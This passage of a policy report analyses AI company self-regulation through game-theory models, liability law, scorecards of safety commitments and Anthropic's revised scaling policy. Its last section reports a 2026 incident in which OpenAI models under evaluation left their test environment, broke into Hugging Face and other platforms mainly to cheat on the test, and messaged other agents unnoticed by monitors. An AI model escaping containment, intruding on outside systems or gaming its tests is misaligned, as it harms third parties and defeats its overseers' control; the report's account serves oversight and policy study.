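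| Chance of detection per round | Weight on the next round needed to sustain a promise | Fine needed in a single round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 4 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 8 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 20 |

Both columns get worse as detection falls, so turning a voluntary promise into law adds less than it seems if nobody has the means to check compliance. The law still has two advantages over the promise. A legislature can raise the fine to make up for weak detection, whereas nobody can order a company to be more patient. A fine also affects only the company that broke the rule, so nobody has to start a race to punish it.

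The two methods also reinforce each other. If companies have a d of 0.5 and the detection rate is 25%, a promise alone fails because it needs a d of 0.8, and a fine alone has to be 8. If the companies have a promise and the regulator can fine them in every round, a fine of 4.8 is enough. The expected fine is then 1.2, so a breach gains only 0.8. If the agreement then collapses, each company earns 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 per round instead of 6. That loss of 3.2 per round, multiplied by the 25% chance of detection, is 0.8, which cancels the gain.

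### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal model of an AI race, treats the race as happening only once. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

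A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the solution takes a few steps. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

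| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in both columns. The percentages mean little, because they depend on a chosen value of µ, which nobody can measure.

Whether information about rivals makes companies safer depends mostly on what they learn. In the repeated game, they learn whether a rival has kept its promise and can respond, so better detection helps sustain the promise. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, they learn how capable a rival is, and there is no later round in which to respond. A team that knows it is far ahead can be safe and still win, but a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front, and close races are common enough that this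 information raises the average risk. An evaluator could therefore help most by reporting whether a company's safeguards are in place while revealing little about how capable its unreleased models are.

The incentive to keep a safety promise also depends heavily on how bad it is to come second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which asks whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, assigns a payoff of 1 to the winner of a safe race and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. W has the same form as enmity but describes the market or the balance of power, not anyone's feelings. If several companies can sell good models side by side, W is small and there is little reason to gamble. If the first company to automate AI research would leave the others behind for good, W is close to 1. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes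 an extreme case, the "suicide region", in which companies invest and deploy as fast as they can although they expect to lose money, because they expect coming second to be even worse.

All of these models assume that players calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people actually play. In each round, paired participants chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The unsafe move paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

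In the main analysis, with 338 participants, people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had just done so. They also tended to play unsafe when they were behind, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, so both need a new test. Unsafe players also endangered only themselves, whereas a catastrophe would be shared. Still, the finding about the rival's last move is what one would expect in a repeated game, and it suggests that warning companies about the size of a risk may affect their behavior less than assuring them that their rivals are holding back.

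### Assumptions that fit AI poorly

The simple game has two identical companies, but the real race has at least half a dozen developers in two rival countries. One member's breach can end an agreement among many, and developers outside the agreement can make restraint unprofitable even if every member keeps its promise. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

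The rounds of the game are also identical, with the same profits and dangers each time. In AI, both grow with each generation of models, and a company whose models help to build their successors may gain more from one early breach than from many later ones. Keeping a promise in early rounds, when a company gives up little by doing so, is then weak evidence that it will keep the promise in a later round, when it would have to give up much more.

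It isn't always clear what counts as a breach. The game has two moves, careful and fast, and everyone can tell them apart, but a real company may shorten a test because it has found a better one, and its rival may mistake this for cheating. Under a rule that ends cooperation for good after a single breach, one such mistake would start a permanent race.

People within a company also have different interests. An executive with valuable shares may gain from a risky launch even if the company later fails, while a safety researcher may care more about the public than about shares or the company's survival. Employees who dislike their company's choices can leave, so competition for staff could favour safety.

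### The race to the top

Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which recruits tell companies why they turned them down, relies on this. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works without central direction and people underestimate it. He accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom, so the outcome depends on which force is stronger.

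Suppose that, in the two-company game, recruits and customers move from a fast company to a careful one, so that the careful company gains R and the fast one loses R. When one company is careful and the other fast, the careful one earns 2 + R and the fast one earns 8 − R. If R is at least 2, each company does at least as well by being careful, whatever its rival does. Once both are careful, neither wins recruits or customers from the other, but either would lose them by going fast. Reputation can thus have the same effect as an expected fine of 2.

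Recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, such as a published framework or an evaluator with an office in the building. They can't easily see how hard a company looked for a flaw in a test. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident law, explains that customers who know a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives its maker a reason to take care even without the threat of a lawsuit. But most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers of the company that caused it, so customers may put little pressure on the company to prevent one.

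Amodei's evidence comes from his conversations with many candidates who accepted his offers, but people who chose a rival because it moved faster had no reason to tell him so. Companies also copy one another in ordinary competition. A rival that improves its security after losing a corporate contract may be doing so to sell a better product, with the safety benefit as a by-product.

Several kinds of evidence would help to tell the two apart. If the race to the top is real, the companies that lose the most recruits for lacking a practice should be the quickest to adopt it, even if it costs money and does not appeal to paying customers, and they should keep it when it becomes expensive. An outside researcher could collect candidates' reasons for declining offers from all the leading companies and compare the dates with later policy changes. The comparison would have to allow for accidents and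 threatened laws, which push every company in the same direction at once. OpenAI's support for embedded evaluators does not settle the question, because it came within weeks of both the OpenAI incident and the White House Accord.

### Why liability cannot carry the burden alone

Liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused. In Shavell's basic liability model, a company spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. If the company has to pay for all the harm, this total is also its own expected cost, so it chooses that level of care without instructions from the state.

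Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds what it can pay, which Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. The safeguard is worth 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, to society. A company that could pay at most $500 billion would save only 1% of that, or $5 billion, in expected liability, so it would refuse to spend $6 billion on the safeguard.

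Uncertain lawsuits make this worse, because a company is liable only for harm it caused, and it may be hard to prove that a particular model helped an attacker. The standard remedy is to multiply the damages by 1/q, where q is the chance that the company has to pay. If half of all injurers escape, courts should double the damages for the rest. This works for ordinary accidents, but a company that is already bankrupt cannot pay double. In the example, a q of one half reduces the safeguard's value to the company from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, and no multiplier can raise it again.

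Liability for negligence may also fail to slow development, because a company pays only if it took less care than the court requires. A company that meets this standard owes nothing, however often it carries out the dangerous activity, and Shavell mentions research and development as an example of conduct that courts may find hard to include in the standard. A developer could test every model properly and still have no reason under negligence law to build fewer models or build them more slowly. Strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careful, would give the developer a reason to do so, within the limits of what it can pay.

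*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues, more hopefully, that sufficiently large liability would deter companies even though nobody could collect damages after an existential disaster. That is hard to believe of a company that knows no court will be able to make it pay. The argument is stronger for large disasters that leave courts and companies functioning. Even then, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that many companies see falling behind competitors as a more pressing threat to their survival than rare and uncertain liability losses.

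One possible fix is to make companies pay for near misses, while they still have money. Thomas (2026) objects in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that someone would first have to define a near miss, and that legislatures and courts would struggle to keep the definition up to date. This is a real difficulty, but it probably doesn't defeat the proposal, since almost any definition would cover an AI agent that breaks into an outside company's computers.

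Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between liability and rules set in advance. For catastrophic AI risk, they point in different directions:

| Consideration | Which approach it favours for catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | Liability, because developers know far more than officials do |
| Whether the company could pay for the harm | Regulation, because the harm could exceed everything it owns |
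| Whether the company might escape a lawsuit | Regulation, because it may be hard to trace the harm to a model |
| The cost of running the system | Liability, because most costs arise only after harm |

A company's ability to pay should matter most here, since a catastrophe, unlike an ordinary accident, could cost more than the company has. That favors regulation over liability, but a regulator that knows too little may demand the wrong safeguards. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone. Voluntary promises can help to connect the two. Wildeford points out that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent, so a safeguard that most of the industry has promised may become the standard for a company that promised nothing. The drawback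 is that a company's lawyers may advise it to promise less.

### Self-regulation under the threat of law

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, partly in work with the legal scholar Ian Ayres, argued that self-regulation works best when the state is visibly able to replace it with tougher regulation. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* starts from the mixed motives of business people. Some obey a rule only if it is profitable, but most obey most of the time because it is the law. A regulator that relies only on persuasion invites the first group to exploit it, while one that begins with punishment antagonises people who meant to comply.

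Braithwaite proposes a pyramid of responses. A regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion and moves up only if the company resists, first to a warning letter, then to a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator forgives it. This makes the strategy much less fragile than one that ends cooperation for good after a single breach. A second pyramid applies to the whole industry, with self-regulation at the bottom and detailed rules with automatic penalties at the top. Braithwaite's central claim is that the threat of the harshest measures keeps most regulation at the bottom of the pyramid. If the state gives up its strongest powers, persuasion and self-regulation become less likely to work.

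The evidence for this was suggestive at best. In a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, Braithwaite and his colleagues found some that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, including a central bank that could take over other banks. Braithwaite acknowledged that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others. An agency might leave its powers unused because companies obey it, or because it is too timid or too friendly with them. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* takes up that worry, objecting that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups influence regulation.

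In the two-company game, a law that forced both companies to be careful would give each of them 6 instead of the 4 they earn by racing. Companies in that position should welcome the law, so the threat of it cannot make them keep a promise. This may explain why an executive such as Amodei asks for legislation. A company might also welcome a law because it would burden smaller competitors, so its support alone does not show its motive. A threat deters a company from breaking its promise only if doing so would leave the company worse off than being careful. This is a reason to penalize individual companies as well as threaten the whole industry with regulation.

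Braithwaite also warned against relying on a single drastic penalty. A regulator whose only real power is to close a television station will almost never use it, and the station's owners know this. Similarly, a US government that regards its leading AI developers as essential to competition with China is unlikely to shut one down over a missed test, so it needs smaller penalties that it would be willing to use.

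Climbing the pyramid also takes time, and forgiveness makes sense only if society survives the first offence. Wildeford gives the example of the Austin Dam, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. A large enough AI disaster might leave no chance to learn from it. For the most dangerous capabilities, the state would therefore have to start higher up the pyramid, for instance by requiring approval before release. It could keep persuasion for late reports and incomplete paperwork.

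## Scorecards of how well companies keep their promises

Every penalty for breaking a safety promise, whether a lost recruit or a fine, depends on somebody noticing the breach. Academics and campaign groups outside the companies have tried to spot breaches by turning promises into checklists and grading companies against them. The oldest promises they have graded in detail are those the Biden administration obtained in 2023. Seven companies made them that July and eight more in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

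### Eight promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each one. It uses only what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
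|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers, including help with weapons and cyberattacks | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | 4 | 53% |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights against thieves and disloyal staff | 3 | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
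| Watermarking | Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | Study harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about AI | 3 | 35% |

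The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

The 53% average overstates how well companies kept the promises that matter for catastrophic risk, because it includes four indicators on watermarking, which does nothing to stop a biological attack. Without those indicators, the average falls to 47%. Many companies also got full marks for watermarking because they made no audio or image models. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84% on watermarking, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for all the dangers listed in the red-teaming commitment, and only they had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

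### How a promise becomes a score

The commitment on model weights shows how the scoring worked. The White House asked companies to keep weights in a suitably secure environment, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to limit access to people whose jobs required it. Wang and colleagues treated each of these requests as an indicator. Two members of the team searched separately for evidence and gave a 1 if the company's documents showed that it had met the indicator, and a 0 otherwise. Across the study, the two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the full team settled the rest.

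Anthropic got a 1 for describing its security measures for weights and another 1 for mentioning an insider risk programme. It got a 0 for access, because its policy discussed tools for managing access without specifically saying that they restricted access to the weights. Its total was two out of three, or 67%. OpenAI and Microsoft also scored 67%, but their 0 was for insider threats.

The average for this commitment depends on the score given to Palantir, which, as far as Wang and colleagues know, does not train frontier models. Counting Palantir as a zero gives the figures in the paper's summary, an average of 17% with 11 companies at zero. The detailed tables give Palantir full marks by default, which raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies at zero.

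A company may score zero even if it kept its promise. Anthropic's 0 for access may only mean that a policy document left out a sentence. Public reporting was the only commitment that required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that companies left their weights unprotected, but much stronger evidence that the public could not find out whether they had. That is still a failure, because one stated purpose of the commitments was to earn public trust.

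A score of 1 can also be misleading. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The White House never said what "protecting children" would require, so the scorers had little choice but to give credit for a constructive step even when the company did something contradictory elsewhere.

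Several companies published their own accounts of how they kept the promises, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with these accounts. Meta said it had shared information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its payments to outsiders who find security flaws, but did not say that these covered flaws in its AI systems. Anthropic keeps a web page that lists what it has done about each of its commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same.

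### Why forum members scored higher

The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. The study doesn't show that membership improves conduct.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because membership could earn a company two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a forum that shares information about risks. That explains at most two of the roughly ten indicators that separate the groups. Most of the rest probably comes from which companies join. The forum's members build the most capable models, and the White House had such models in mind when it obtained the promises. Some of the other signatories hardly develop models. Large AI developers may also have more staff to write documents that earn points.

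Wang and colleagues scored each company only once. A researcher could learn more by grading the conduct of Amazon and Meta before and after they joined the forum in May 2024, and comparing the change with that of a similar company that stayed out.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

One part of the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because each company promised to publish a document by a fixed date. Shortly after the February 2025 deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. By December 2025, four more companies had signed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve of the 20 with published policies. The eight without one included all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency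 Preparedness in China* (2025).

The signatories promised in Seoul to stop development if safeguards fell short, but METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve published policies. It found none in those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. Eight of the 20 signatories, or 40%, had therefore published a policy with such conditions.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks much more closely. They work at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, and took their 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention it, to 100%. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

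Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the companies were measured against the methods of nuclear operators, who have had decades to develop them. Stelling and colleagues therefore calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything. The largest gap was in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. No company had a real process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already thought of.

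These grades cover only the text of the frameworks. A company can get credit for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything, and it can lose marks by not writing down its good practices. Stelling and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%.

The 2025 scores are already out of date for some companies. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had graded. Companies had already been revising their policies before then, and MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) noted that Meta's score from SaferAI had risen from 14% to 22% in about a year.

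### The AI Safety Index

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, staff collected evidence on nine companies until June 3 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas, which range from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they liked. The overall grade is the average across the six areas.

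| Company | White House promises, evidence to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Text of safety framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety practice, June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
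| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Z.ai and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, but more than two years later neither had published a framework. Grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems at least as capable as humans. The best grade in that category was a D+. The reviewers also found that no company had run controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

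The companies' main chance to reply was a survey of 35 questions from the institute. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered for the previous edition. Some of the answers were unflattering. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. Such candour is useful, and the index rewards it slightly by counting a response to the survey as one of its 37 indicators.

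Between December 2025 and July 2026, the top companies' scores hardly changed. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic went from 2.67 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to 2.66. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, too small a drop to be meaningful. Lower-ranked companies' scores changed more, with Meta rising from 1.10 to 1.32 and xAI falling from 1.17 to 0.65. Even these changes may partly reflect differences in method, because the panel had gained a member and the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

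The reviewers' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it. A scorecard that graded each company against its latest policy would miss this problem, since a company can comply more easily after lowering its own standard.

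The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, has an interest in the results. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and some of the reviewers run advocacy groups. The institute publishes the evidence behind the grades, but a panel less worried about AI might have given the same evidence higher marks, especially for existential safety. The evidence also predates the White House Accord and Anthropic's decision to give METR's evaluators access, which was the company's main attempt to answer the criticism that it had no independent audit.

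### How much the agreement is worth

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all three columns of the table. The graders also agree that thresholds are vague and that outsiders have little power to check a company's decisions. The scorecards are not fully independent, however, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks, although its own reviewers did the grading. All three scorecards also rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a company that publishes a lot has an advantage in each of them. A lack of published information prevented the institute from assessing how well companies protect their model weights, and it also explains why Wang and colleagues found so many zeros.

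Differences in method usually explain why the rankings differ. Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind for the text of its framework but did worse on the index. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta describes its threat scenarios in more detail, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases that leave it free to decide later. The index also counts published research and testing, where Google DeepMind is stronger. A one-point gap is too small to matter when scorers have to choose between "partially" and "moderately" addressed.

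Percentages from different scorecards are not comparable, because the graders asked different questions. Amazon scored 58% in a 2023 rapid review of companies' safety policies by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 67% for its White House promises and 18% for its framework. These differences do not reflect changes in Amazon's conduct. The graders who assessed its framework asked much harder questions than the others.

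### Whether the practices lower risk

None of these grades measures how dangerous a company's models are. A company could publish an excellent framework, test its models thoroughly and still release one that helps somebody cause a catastrophe. Catastrophes are also too rare for anyone to check whether companies with high grades cause fewer of them.

Two projects reported in December 2026 come closer by testing the models themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests, even when a user tries common tricks, while still answering harmless ones. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) described a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. The tracker showed large differences between models, with the worst results among open-weight models, whose weights anyone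 can download. Such tests can show that a company's models behave worse than its policies suggest. However, they measure behaviour under test conditions, and a model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests may not be safe if an attacker can try a thousand times.

### Whether companies would have done it anyway

A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything. All 16 companies met the White House indicator on reporting their models' capabilities, but a company that wants to sell a model has to tell customers what the model can do. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report, within about six months of making a promise, what they did differently because of it. Without a record of what a company did before its promise, outsiders can only guess whether the promise made a difference.

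The Seoul commitments offer slightly better evidence, because they had a deadline. Some companies had published frameworks before the summit, starting in September 2023, so the promise can't have caused those. But according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), over half of the twelve or more companies with frameworks announced them in 2025, the year the deadline fell. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, had still published none by mid-2026. This suggests that the promise pushed some companies to write a framework. At about the same time, however, lawmakers in Europe and California were working on rules that would require one, and a company that expected such a law had reason to start writing whether or not it had signed in Seoul.

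## How companies behaved when promises became costly

Publishing a safety framework takes little more than staff time. Delaying a model, or admitting that a model has broken into another company's computers, hurts a company far more. Several frontier developers faced such situations in 2026. Their actions are better evidence about self-regulation than their earlier written promises, although the episodes are few and most accounts come from the companies themselves or from people in dispute with them.

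### Anthropic's promise to hold back unsafe models

Anthropic's change of policy is the easiest episode to check because both versions are public. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, omits that commitment.

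| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model whose required safeguards are not ready | Use interim measures that give the same assurance; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights | Keep safeguards at least as strong as the existing ones; no general duty to withdraw a model |
| Training a more capable model | Pause until the required security is in place | Delay in certain situations that depend on competitors |
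| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at the highest threshold for AI research | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when a model comes out | A risk report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |

Anthropic mainly cited competition. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a collective action problem with an extra premise, that the public is safer if Anthropic stays near the front. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

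Anthropic kept its old promise once, in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards at what it called a reasonable cost. It later dropped the promise, which had never yet required it to pause while other developers continued. Anthropic wrote that no developer had yet been in that position, but that it seemed likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also blamed the state of the science and of politics. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a pass did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Such evidence was unlikely to persuade rivals or governments to act, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness. Anthropic also cited the view of RAND, a research organisation,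 that the strictest level of security in RAND's report is not yet possible and will probably need help from national security agencies.

How much Anthropic gave up depends on a footnote in the 2025 version, which let it lower its own requirements if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the original 2023 version had allowed this only in an extreme emergency. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* but granted that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that the old text read as unconditional and that Anthropic employees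 had never described it otherwise. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its word.

Anthropic rewrote the policy through its ordinary procedure, which requires the board's approval, instead of invoking the footnote. It therefore broke no rule about amendments. That is a weak defence, because a company that can lawfully rewrite a promise whenever it becomes hard to keep has committed itself to little.

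The timing also looks suspicious. On February 10, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model could replace an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed that threshold, the old policy required the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the danger from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level. Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold, leaving only a higher one for AI research. In Anthropic's favour, it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model anyway. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

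The new policy still requires delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic must delay until it matches them. Neither condition applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, so the policy requires no delay in what seems the most likely situation. Anthropic itself decides whether the conditions apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still lists the section on competitors.

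Anthropic dropped a promise to pause in February and clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It probably used that freedom when it delayed training in November, since the clause about leading did not apply with rivals so close. Outsiders can't easily rely on this kind of restraint, because nobody could have predicted the delay from the policy or complained if it had not happened.

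Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They liked the new risk reports, though these rely largely on what the company says about itself. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on the policy, the power to request external reviews of the reports. Williams and Freund still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken similar pledges. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that three rivals did weaken theirs, but nobody has shown that Anthropic's example was the cause.

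### Models that left their tests

The incidents of summer 2026 concerned the more basic expectation that a company can keep an unreleased model inside its own test environment. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models to measure how well they could attack software. According to KQED, nobody had told the models to leave the test environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for ways to cheat on the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that the models had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

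OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supplies most of the dates:

- Late May: An OpenAI team saw an agent use the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents.
- June: An alert did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.
- July 5: After the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident, repaired the affected service and later let the tests resume. The leaders in charge did not know how much the agents had been communicating.
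- July 11 and 12: Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- July 16: Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, disclosed it to the public.
- July 19: An alert about activity in OpenAI's own network started an investigation, which reached the Hugging Face break-in the next day.
- July 21: OpenAI notified Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement.

Hugging Face had therefore found the attack and called the FBI before OpenAI, whose models had carried it out, noticed it. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it went public within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report within weeks, and on August 26 it delivered one that was embarrassing in places. However, OpenAI was slow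 to notice the attack, and roughly eight weeks passed between the first observation in May and the disclosure.

OpenAI already had the technology to notice sooner. It used automated monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI calculated afterwards that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The company had put its strongest protections on the models that customers used and weaker ones on these evaluations, which were more dangerous.

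Critics also asked whether OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold. The founder of The Midas Project told Fortune that, on a plain reading, the models had reached that threshold for cyberattacks (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). When Fortune asked, OpenAI did not answer directly. In August it wrote that its next models, the Astra class, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it tightened their monitoring. It was still up to OpenAI to decide whether the model behind the break-in had already reached the threshold.

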